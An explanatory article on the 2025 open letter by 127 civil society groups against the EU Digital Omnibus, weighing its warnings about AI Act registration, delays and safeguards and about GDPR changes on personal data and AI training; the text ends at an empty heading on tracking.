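# The 2025 civil society open letter against the EU Digital Omnibus

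## What did the letter say, and who signed it?

On 13 November 2025, 127 organisations sent the European Commission an open letter titled "The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights". They included European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, and Access Now, which works on the same issues internationally. The signatories asked the Commission to halt the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data protection, device privacy and AI laws. They warned that the package would be "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The Commission published it as planned on 19 November. The AI Omnibus, one half of the package, became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but the other half, the Data Omnibus, was still before the European Parliament in late 2026.

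### The three laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. It allows a company or public authority to use information about a person only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or legitimate interest. A company relying on legitimate interest must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned, as heise online explained in *EU wants to weaken GDPR*. The GDPR also gives people the right to see, correct and delete data about themselves, and Article 9 sets stricter limits for sensitive data, such as data on health, political opinions or sexual orientation.

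The ePrivacy rules protect confidential communications and the contents of people's devices. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a website or app generally needs a user's consent before it stores information on a phone or computer or reads what is already there. Most people know this rule through cookie banners, but it covers other tracking techniques.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. High-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring or agencies use to decide on benefits, carry the strictest duties short of a ban. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Many of the high-risk duties the signatories were defending were not due to begin until August 2026.

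### How an omnibus becomes law

An omnibus is a single legal act that changes many others at once. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traced this one to Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness and to the Commission's February 2025 work programme, which aimed to cut companies' reporting burdens by at least 25 per cent. By Brussels' count, it was the Commission's seventh "simplification" package, heise online reported in *EU Commission launches "Digital Package" with "Omnibus"*.

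Much of the dispute concerns the steps the Commission skips when it uses this method. According to noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, an omnibus leaves out the impact assessment and gives legal services and specialist units less time to comment. noyb considered that acceptable for simple, uncontentious improvements but not for changes to core definitions. Some months later, the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, took a similar view in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), criticising the lack of a comprehensive assessment behind what it regarded as substantive changes.

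An omnibus follows the same path as most EU legislation. After the Commission publishes its proposal, Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each adopt a position on it. Their negotiators then settle the differences in meetings known as trilogues. In mid-November 2025, the Commission had not yet published its proposal, so Parliament and the Council had no text to work on. The signatories addressed their demands to the Commission because only it could drop or rewrite the text at that stage.

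### Earlier warnings

EDRi had opposed any reopening of the GDPR for months. Earlier in 2025, the Commission had proposed a change to the regulation that it presented as small. EDRi argued at the time that this would open the door to bigger changes, as it recalled in *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return*. When the Commission collected views on the planned omnibus between 16 September and 14 October, EDRi warned in its submission against drastic changes to privacy law through what it called non-democratic mechanisms.

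Other coalitions had already raised the same concern. In September 2025, 470 organisations signed a statement against deregulation that covered social and environmental rules as well as digital ones. EDRi's *The EU weakens the rules that safeguard people and the environment* summarised their request that lawmakers leave existing rules in place long enough for authorities to apply and enforce them. That same month, more than 40 NGOs and individuals urged the Commission to resist American pressure to weaken EU digital laws, in a letter published as AlgorithmWatch's *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats* (2025). EDRi's *Open letter* reported that 52 organisations, experts and academics had written to oppose any delay to the AI Act. The November letter drew on this existing campaign, and its signatories treated the Digital Omnibus as the latest part of a wider programme of deregulation.

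### The leak

The Commission's drafts became public in early November 2025. noyb credits the first report to MLex, a subscription news service on regulation. Reuters followed, as did the German site netzpolitik.org, which published the text itself. Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus* reports that journalists in Brussels were analysing a leaked version by 6 November. On 10 November, POLITICO's *Brussels knifes privacy to feed the AI boom* (O'Regan, 2025) described far-reaching changes to the GDPR that would benefit AI developers.

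datenrecht.ch's *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts* described two drafts, one on data law and one on the AI Act. The first would narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data, and add new grounds for reading information on people's devices. According to Brussels insiders cited by noyb, some Commission units had five working days to comment on more than 180 pages. noyb also pointed to two other leaked papers. In one, almost all the governments that had given their views wanted no change to the GDPR. The other came from Germany, which wanted a major reform, and noyb thought many passages of the Commission's draft copied German demands.

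The Commission had announced the omnibus and held a consultation in the autumn. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the consultation asked about cookies, tracking technologies and the "smooth application" of the AI Act, but that page does not list a new definition of personal data among the topics. In noyb's *Open letter* (2025), a separate appeal to two commissioners, noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that the consultation had given no notice of the deepest changes and that the Commission had not gathered evidence for them.

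The 127 organisations were therefore responding to an internal draft that the Commission had not adopted and could still change. Their wording partly reflects this. They wrote of "forthcoming" proposals and of what the Commission would "reportedly" do, but in the passage on AI registration they referred to "the proposed changes" as if a proposal existed. This matters when testing their claims, because the November proposal was close to the leaked draft but not identical. For instance, IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* noted that the Commission had dropped a contested change on sensitive data.

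### The argument

The launch version, preserved as Digitale Gesellschaft's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), begins by rejecting the Commission's description of its plan as a "technical streamlining" of digital law. The signatories called the plan a covert attempt to dismantle Europe's strongest protections against digital threats. They said earlier omnibus packages had already put social and environmental protections at risk under the same label.

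The body of the letter makes a series of more specific claims, in this order:

- Unless the Commission changed course, the package would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history.
- The Commission was using rushed and opaque processes "designed to avoid democratic oversight".
- It would weaken the only clear rule, part of the ePrivacy framework, that stops companies and governments from constantly tracking what people do on their devices. Phones, cars and smart homes would become much easier to control, and information about where people go, and with whom, would be exposed.
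- It would remove some of the AI Act's safeguards against unsafe and discriminatory AI, and delay key elements such as penalties for selling dangerous systems.
- Developers of AI tools that could affect important decisions, such as access to benefits, would have to register in a public database under the existing law. Under the changes, providers could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves from all obligations", and neither the public nor the authorities would know.
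- Changes to the GDPR would hollow it out by allowing companies "to mark their own homework", and would do so irreversibly.
- Technology companies would find it easier to train AI systems that consume large amounts of personal data, energy and water.

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Whether a provider can escape registration, or whether penalties start later, can be checked against the legal text. "The biggest rollback in EU history" is harder to check because the signatories did not say which earlier rollbacks they meant or how they measured size. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that signed the letter, made a comparison over a shorter period. Its *Briefing on the leaked EU Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), published the same day as the letter, described the most significant retrenchment in digital rights "in a generation".

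The letter offers little evidence for its legal claims. It cites no article numbers and quotes nothing from the leaked draft. noyb had published that kind of detail separately, in an annotated table of the draft provisions. The letter's most concrete evidence is about tracking. A press investigation had shown that commercially available location data could reveal the home addresses of EU officials and people's visits to clinics and places of worship. The signatories argued that weaker rules would "legitimise those abuses". But the trade in location data developed under the existing rules, so the example supports their call for stronger enforcement at least as well as their case against the amendments. They conceded elsewhere in the letter that GDPR enforcement needed to improve.

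The signatories wrote that if the EU wanted to make compliance easier, it should give companies and authorities better guidance and tools and leave the laws themselves alone. Near the end, they accused the EU of recasting a list of laws as "red tape", including the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Open Internet Regulation and the directive on corporate sustainability due diligence. None of these four is among the laws that Rijo says the Digital Omnibus amends, so the signatories' complaint went beyond this one package.

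The letter closes with three demands. The Commission should immediately halt any attempt to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy framework, the AI Act or other core digital rights protections. It should reaffirm the EU's commitment to rights-based digital governance, including strong enforcement. It should also uphold institutional accountability, let civil society and affected communities participate meaningfully, and preserve the integrity of the democratic process.

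Read literally, the first demand rules out even amendments that would help small firms without weakening anyone's rights. Another signatory, noyb, had acknowledged that some clarifications in the leaked draft might help such firms. The coalition asked for the laws not to be reopened at all, and did not try to sort acceptable amendments from unacceptable ones.

### The date and the number of signatories

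Agence Europe reported that the letter was published on Tuesday 11 November, but the signatories' own records point to Thursday 13 November. *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), from the European Network Against Racism (ENAR), bears that date, as do two other signatories' announcements, European Civic Forum's *Joint letter* (2025) and ECNL's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). In a joint press release that Amnesty International (2025) published on 13 November, German signatories said the letter was sent "today".

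The confusion probably comes from a smaller, earlier letter by noyb, EDRi and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Its date may have been mistakenly attached to the larger letter. noyb announced the smaller letter on 11 November and added an update on 13 November saying that 127 organisations had sent "another open letter". Agence Europe also covered the smaller letter, in *Noyb believes European Commission is jeopardising fundamental rights of European citizens*, two issues before its report on the larger one.

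The launch version of the letter gives the number of signatories as 127 and lists 127 names. The German press release gives 128, as does Digitale Gesellschaft's *Die EU muss die hart erkämpften Schutzmaßnahmen für digitale Menschenrechte aufrechterhalten*, but the copy of the same German text from the Chaos Computer Club (2025), a German hackers' association, gives 127. More organisations joined after the launch, and the updated version, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, gives 133 but lists 132 names. The five added names are the CyberPeace Institute, Datenpunks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Dutch foundation SDBN and Sugus. The safest figures are 127 at launch and 132 named organisations later.

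### The signatories

Digital rights and technology policy groups are the largest group of signatories. Besides EDRi, Access Now and noyb, they include Bits of Freedom from the Netherlands, the Panoptykon Foundation from Poland and Homo Digitalis from Greece. Large human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19 also signed. The professional association of German data protection officers signed too. Its members advise companies on GDPR compliance, so they know first-hand the burdens the Commission said it wanted to cut.

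Trade unions broadened the list of signatories, which included the Austrian Trade Union Federation, the European Public Service Union, the confederation CESI and Serbia's UGS Nezavisnost. Workers had a direct stake in the GDPR changes. noyb gave the example of an employee who requests a record of hours worked for a dispute over unpaid time. Under the leaked draft, the employer could have refused the request as abusive.

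The environmental signatories include the European Environmental Bureau, Friends of the Earth Ireland and Austria's GLOBAL 2000. Their work relates to the letter's passages on energy, water and the earlier omnibus packages. Two consumer groups also signed, the Norwegian Consumer Council and the Spanish federation CECU. The European Disability Forum and the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) represent people for whom a flawed automated decision can be especially harmful. ENAR said it signed because it expected digital deregulation to entrench racial inequalities online, where biased AI systems and inadequate moderation already let hate speech spread.

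Some signatories are based outside the EU. Privacy International is British, AlgorithmWatch CH is Swiss, and the Open Markets Institute and WITNESS, which joined in the week of the launch, are American. Several others are from Norway, which applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area but has no vote on EU legislation. One Norwegian signatory, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, is a public authority, so the usual shorthand "127 civil society organisations" is slightly inaccurate. The letter's own wording is "civil society organisations, trade unions and defenders of the public interest".

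The total also overstates the number of independent signatories. EDRi is an association, and some of its members, such as Bits of Freedom and the Chaos Computer Club, also signed separately. AlgorithmWatch appears twice, once for Germany and once for Switzerland. Still, the list shows that concern about the leaked draft had spread well beyond privacy specialists within about a week.

Organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as the Future of Life Institute, did not sign. The letter covers discrimination, surveillance, personal data and AI's use of resources, but does not mention loss of control over AI systems. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, also did not sign. The list of signatories does not explain either absence. With so little time between the leak and the launch, some groups may not have been asked or may not have cleared the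 text internally. However, on 27 February 2026 BEUC joined 28 other organisations in signing the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to EU Institutions* (2026), which criticised the Digital Omnibus as deregulation that could strengthen the dominance of large technology companies. Consumer associations also signed a further appeal on the package's first anniversary, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

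## Were the warnings about the AI Act right?

The AI claims are the easiest part of the letter to check, because lawmakers have finished amending the AI Act. The warning about secret exemptions was mostly right about the November proposal, though overstated, and Parliament and the Council later removed most of the reason for it. The duties on high-risk AI systems were indeed delayed, as were the fines for breaching them. Some safeguards also became weaker, but two of the changes that critics now cite were added by lawmakers in 2026 and were not in the November proposal.

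### Could providers secretly exempt themselves?

The signatories used the example of AI tools that affect whether people can get benefits. Suppose a company sells a welfare office software that sorts benefit applications. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, and assessing eligibility for public benefits is one of them. Under the original Act, a provider (the company that develops or sells a system) could still avoid the high-risk duties, in four steps:

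1. The company checks its tool against Article 6(3). This exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that checks whether an application is complete might qualify. Software that profiles applicants, for instance by scoring each one for fraud risk, never does.
2. The company decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It needs no authority's approval.
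3. Under Article 6(4), it writes down its assessment before selling the tool and gives the document to national authorities if they ask.
4. Under Article 49(2), it registers itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

Providers could therefore already exempt themselves. The Commission proposed to remove the fourth step, registration. datenrecht.ch described the leaked draft as reducing registration duties for systems with narrow or procedural tasks. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the AI half of the November proposal, also referred to "reducing the registration burden" in its introduction, but its legal text deleted the duty for these systems altogether. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk. The proposal kept the duty to document the assessment and produce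 it on request.

The phrase "all obligations" was wrong because the company would still have had to document its reasoning, and the GDPR and the AI Act's bans and transparency rules would still have applied to the tool.

The signatories had a better case on secrecy. Without a database entry, the public would have had no official source showing that a provider had exempted its tool. Authorities could have demanded the assessment, but only from a company they already knew about. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, inspectors can use the database to look for wrongly classified systems, and the November proposal would have left out the systems they needed to check. The claim that authorities would not know about these exemptions was too absolute as a statement of law, but it described a real practical problem.

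Lawmakers then kept the registration duty. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The regulation leaves Articles 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged but deletes two items from the registration form: the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and the list of countries where the system is available.

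The company in the example must still identify itself, describe what its tool is for and state which exemption it relies on. A benefits claimant who finds the entry will not learn why the company thinks the exemption applies, or whether the tool is on sale in the claimant's country. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but Article 6(4) gives the claimant no such right.

The AI Omnibus postponed Article 6, which contains the duty to document the assessment, to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Article 49 was not postponed, but it applies only once a provider has reached a conclusion under Article 6(3), so the company seems to have nothing to register before that date.

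### Which duties and fines start later?

In the letter, published on EDRi's website, the signatories warned of delays to "penalties for selling dangerous AI systems". The clearest delay to penalties in the leaked draft concerned Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the law firm CMS's *LEAKED* (2025), published three days before the letter, the draft gave systems already on the market a year to comply, with fines starting on 2 August 2027. Unmarked images can mislead people, but most readers would not take "dangerous AI systems" to mean systems that fail to watermark their output.

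The signatories' wording fits the high-risk duties better. datenrecht.ch reported that the leaked draft also included a possible delay to the AI Act's deadlines, because standards were late and governments had been slow to name authorities. Delaying the deadlines would also delay the penalties, since no authority can fine a company for breaching a duty that does not yet apply.

The November proposal would have delayed the high-risk duties until after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case it never did. Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

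| Duty | Original AI Act | Leaked draft | November proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems (such as hiring or benefits tools) | 2 August 2026 | Possible change | 6 months after the Commission's decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, systems in regulated products (such as medical devices) | 2 August 2027 | Possible change | 12 months after the Commission's decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
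| Marking of AI output, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Fines from 2 August 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

The fixed dates for high-risk systems are the latest dates the Commission proposed. This gave companies certainty, but the public lost the chance that the duties would begin sooner if standards arrived early. Lawmakers were stricter than the Commission on marking AI-generated content, cutting the extra time for existing systems from six months to four, ending on 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

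The delay will have a permanent effect on some systems. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they began, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council tied this cut-off to the new dates and clarified that one lawfully sold unit covers later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, which would have applied to it under the original timetable. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

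The warning about penalties was right for high-risk systems but not for the practices that the AI Act treats as most harmful, such as manipulative AI and social scoring. The bans on those practices have applied since February 2025 and the fines for breaking them since August 2025, and the AI Omnibus changed neither date.

### Were late standards a good reason for delay?

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The AI Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, requiring for example that a system be accurate and that people be able to oversee it. European standardisation organisations are meant to turn those terms into specifications that engineers can follow and test. If a company complies with an officially recognised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal duty the standard covers.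 Without a standard, the company has to work out how to meet the duty, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears.

The European Commission added that governments were late to name supervisory authorities and the bodies that check systems before sale. It estimated that its AI proposal as a whole could save €297 million to €433 million. Parliament and the Council accepted the argument about standards and repeated it in the recitals of the adopted law.

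The signatories had called for better guidance instead. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), which also signed the letter, argued in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* that delay would itself create legal uncertainty and penalise providers committed to respecting fundamental rights. Those providers had prepared for August 2026, while competitors who had waited gained another sixteen months. After the AI Omnibus was adopted, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) argued more broadly that powerful companies had learned they could wait until a rule was about to start, call it too difficult and ask for a shortcut.

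The case for some delay was strong. When the signatories wrote, the main deadline was less than nine months away, and better guidance would not have produced the missing standards or authorities in time. The signatories did not explain how a small provider was supposed to show compliance in August 2026. But the lack of standards justifies only a change of dates, not letting providers file less information in a public database or softening a training duty that had applied since February 2025.

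The fixed dates also only partly solve the original problem. The adopted law requires the Commission to have support measures ready in good time, but the high-risk duties will start whether or not it does. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. If standards are late again, companies will have the same grounds for asking for another delay.

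### Which safeguards did the AI Omnibus weaken?

The signatories named only registration and penalties as safeguards against unsafe and discriminatory AI that they expected to lose. EDRi later named several others, including those on AI literacy, oversight by fundamental rights bodies, the use of sensitive data to detect bias, and machinery.

**AI literacy.** The original Article 4 required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. Cuatrecasas reported that Parliament resisted, and the final text closely follows Parliament's wording. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This safeguard is weaker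 than the original but much stronger than the Commission's proposal.

Article 77 originally let fundamental rights bodies request AI Act documentation directly. An equality body investigating a benefits tool, for example, had only to inform the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems on sale. It must now request the documents from that authority, which has to provide them without undue delay, getting them from the company if necessary. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly. The extra step could slow an investigation, but the body still has access to the evidence.

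To find out whether a tool rejects disabled applicants more often than others, a developer usually needs to know which applicants are disabled. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data for this purpose when strictly necessary. The Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, and lowering the test to "necessary". Parliament and the Council accepted the extension but restored "strictly necessary". Anyone relying on the permission must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

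This change only partly supports the signatories' claim. More organisations may now handle data about people's health, ethnicity or beliefs, which increases the risk to privacy, but the same data can expose discrimination that would otherwise go unnoticed. The wider dispute over training AI on personal data concerns the Data Omnibus.

High-risk AI in machinery no longer falls directly under most of the AI Act. This change is probably the largest reduction in the Act's reach, and it was not in the November proposal. The Commission must instead write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament had wanted to treat all the product laws in the same group this way, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery.

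The European Parliament and Council required a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and listed the provisions that the new rules must reflect. The list covers risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. It leaves out Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems and requires employers to tell workers before using one on them. Unless the Commission or another law fills that gap, workers could lose this protection where the AI is part of a machine.

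Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control no longer qualifies unless its failure could endanger someone's health or safety. A camera system that checks finished goods for scratches, for example, would normally fall outside the definition. Companies will still make the first judgement about what their product is for.

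### What did lawmakers add?

The adopted law also contains two bans that the Commission had not proposed. One covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. They carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

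Providers break these rules if they design a system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break them only by using a system for that purpose. The signatories could not have taken these bans into account in November 2025. The bans do not restore any of the safeguards discussed above, but they make the AI Omnibus more than a deregulation measure.

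The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, also gained powers. It alone now supervises most AI systems that a company or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines, including daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

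The leaked draft already gave the AI Office a larger supervisory role, as CMS reported, but the signatories did not mention this even though they wanted stronger enforcement of digital law. The effect of these powers will depend on staffing. The European Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time posts and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff.

### Did the AI Omnibus change too little?

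Some critics of the AI Act were disappointed that the Digital Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems. She called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only gained time. White & Case likewise told businesses that the later deadlines did not materially reduce the work required of them.

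Raposo's description fits most stand-alone high-risk systems. A company that sells a new hiring tool in 2028 will face almost the same requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight as the original Act would have imposed in August 2026. The description fits machinery less well, because protection there now depends on rules that the Commission has until August 2028 to put in place.

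## Were the warnings about data protection and tracking right?

The Data Omnibus has no final text yet, so the signatories' three claims about data can only be judged provisionally. Their warning that companies would "mark their own homework" was largely right about the November proposal, although governments have since removed much of the change that prompted it. Their warning about AI training is the best supported so far, because the Council position keeps the kind of rule they objected to. They were also right that the consent rule for phones and computers would gain exceptions, but none of those exceptions covers their example, the trade in location data.

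The table follows four of the disputed changes from the leak to the Council position.

| Change | Leaked draft | November proposal | First Council compromise, February 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Data is personal only for those able to identify the person | Change deleted | Definition kept, new rule on pseudonymised data |
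| Sensitive data | Narrower definition | Definition kept, new exceptions for AI and biometric checks | Exceptions tightened | AI exception kept for data collected incidentally |
| AI and legitimate interest | Easier training | New Article 88c | Article 88c untouched | Similar rule in Article 88bis |
| Access to devices without consent | New grounds | Four purposes | Untouched | Six purposes |

### Would companies "mark their own homework"?

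The signatories did not say which GDPR change they meant. The new definition of personal data fits best, because it determines whether the GDPR applies. Information currently counts as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. Under the November proposal, it would have been personal data only for a company that could identify the person itself. The proposal would also have let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain companies, as EDRi's *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk* pointed out.

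Suppose a pharmacy chain replaces its customers' names with codes and sends their purchase histories to a research firm. The chain keeps the list that links codes to names, so the histories remain personal data for the chain, and it needs a legal ground for sharing them. The research firm cannot get the list and has no other realistic way to identify anyone. Under the November proposal, the histories would not be personal data for the firm. Customers could not ask the firm for a copy or demand deletion, and the GDPR would not require it to keep the records secure.

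If the research firm sells the histories to an advertising company that can match them with its own customer files, they become personal data for the advertising company. But the November proposal stated that a later recipient's ability to identify people would not make the data personal for the seller, so the research firm could have treated the sale as outside the GDPR.

The Commission said it was writing existing case law into the regulation. The Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The case concerned comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The Board replaced names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court accepted that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who receives it. It also held that the Board's duty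 to tell people about the transfer did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

Supporters of the new definition also saw practical benefits. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, argued that the GDPR should not apply in full to an organisation that cannot realistically identify anyone, and that the change would give companies a reason to pseudonymise more data. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* replied that the Court had ruled on one set of facts and had not redefined personal data in general. EDRi also expected more confusion, since companies would have to reassess a dataset each time it was combined, transferred or reused.

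The Commission was right that whether a record is personal data can depend on who holds it. Its sentence about later recipients is much harder to defend, because the Court has also held that data can become personal for a company that passes it to someone able to identify people.

The homework metaphor exaggerates how much would have changed. Companies already make the first judgement about whether the GDPR applies to them, and a regulator or court can overrule it. EDRi gave the example of a supermarket that declares its loyalty card records non-personal because it does not identify anyone. But the test in the November proposal was whether the supermarket could reasonably identify its customers, and a shop that holds their contact details can. The more realistic danger was that people would never learn of such a decision and so could not challenge it, because a company that decides the GDPR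 does not apply has little reason to tell anyone.

Governments soon removed the new definition. According to EDRi, the first compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026), deleted both the definition and the Commission's new power. Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described these as the two main amendments.

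The Council position later brought back part of the idea. It leaves the wording of the definition alone but adds an Article 25a on pseudonymisation (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people concerned. If the recipient passes it to someone who can, that transfer counts as processing personal data. The research firm in the example could still keep the purchase histories outside the GDPR, but it could not sell them to the advertising company on that basis. If it were only analysing them on the pharmacy chain's behalf, it would remain under the GDPR throughout.

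The metaphor also fits some less prominent changes. The November proposal would have let a company refuse a request for access to personal data if it had reasonable grounds to believe the request was abusive. EDRi reported that the February compromise required the company to demonstrate abusive intent. The compromise also dropped a change that would have made fully automated decisions easier to justify.

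The case is clearer for data breaches, which a company must currently report to the authority unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk. Cornelißen noted that under the Council position, a company would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so. Because the company assesses the risk itself, authorities would hear about fewer of the cases it might have misjudged.

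### What happened to sensitive data?

The leaked draft would have limited the stricter protection of Article 9 to data that directly reveals something sensitive, but much sensitive information is inferred. In 2021, Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr for sharing data with advertisers, because simply using the app revealed a person's sexual orientation. EDRi cited the case to show that data can be sensitive even when people state nothing about their sexuality. The leaked draft would have put the protection of such data in doubt.

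The Commission dropped this change before publication, so the signatories' fear that people would lose control over their sensitive information applied more to the leaked draft than to the November proposal.

But the proposal created new exceptions. One covered biometric identity checks, such as unlocking an account with a face scan, if the data stayed under the person's control. In February the Council Presidency, which chairs the governments' negotiations, limited this exception to one-to-one verification and required a basis in EU or national law. Another exception let sensitive data remain in AI training datasets if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

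### Would AI companies find it easier to train on personal data?

A company that relies on legitimate interest does not ask for consent. In EDRi's example, a language-learning app wants to train a speech recognition model on its users' recordings. The company must have a lawful interest in building the model, need the recordings for that purpose, and conclude that the users' rights do not outweigh its interest. Children's recordings, or recordings that users expected to stay private, would count against the company. Users can object, and an authority can find that the company struck the wrong balance.

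Cornelißen wrote that AI developers often rely on legitimate interest already as a legal ground for processing personal data, but that its use for training is legally disputed. Article 88c of the November proposal would have confirmed that they may rely on it to develop and operate AI. ICLE welcomed the clarification and noted that the article included safeguards and an unconditional right to object.

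The right to object may offer less protection than it appears to. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* described objecting as largely theoretical once a model has been trained on the data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. EDRi added that people have no way of knowing which datasets contain their data. A right to object protects them best if companies notify them before training begins.

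The Council's February compromise left the legitimate interest article unchanged. A second compromise, dated 15 April, removed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the removal as final. The article was still missing from the May text described in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By September it was back as Article 88bis in a leaked text from the Irish Presidency, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) by ETUCE, a federation of education unions. ETUCE urged governments to reject the article, but they included it in their October position.

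Commentators disagree about how far Article 88bis goes. noyb's *AI* (2026) called it "digital expropriation" and argued that it would automatically place AI companies' interests above people's rights. noyb also wrote that the Council's added safeguards merely refer to GDPR provisions that would apply anyway. Cornelißen read the article more narrowly, as referring to the ordinary legitimate interest ground, so that the usual balancing test would still apply.

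Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, and noyb's claim that companies could do "basically anything" is too strong. But noyb has identified a real weakness. The safeguards include the existing right to object under Article 21, which generally requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and so appears weaker than the unconditional right in the November proposal. A specific article on AI could also make authorities and courts more willing to accept a company's assessment, even if the balancing test formally remains.

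The Council was stricter on sensitive data. According to Cornelißen, such data may appear in training material only incidentally, and a company that finds it must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's output and away from third parties. EDRi objected that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems.

The signatories were right that the package would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Companies do not currently need consent for this, so the change is smaller than it would otherwise be, but it would remove much of the legal uncertainty that now makes some of them cautious.

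The signatories' supporting points are weaker. They wrote that AI consumes vast resources without its benefits "being clearly evidenced", which was too sweeping even in November 2025. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for example, had found in *Generative AI at Work* that customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. The signatories would have done better to question whether companies need personal data without consent, since such results do not show that they do.

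The signatories linked to a UN Environment Programme page on energy and water. The concern has a basis, since the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030. However, the amendments do not regulate energy or water, and training a given model uses the same amount of electricity whether the legal basis for using the data is consent or legitimate interest. The amendments would increase consumption only if easier access to data led companies to train or run more AI, and the signatories offered no evidence of the size of that effect.

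### Would companies and governments find it easier to track people?

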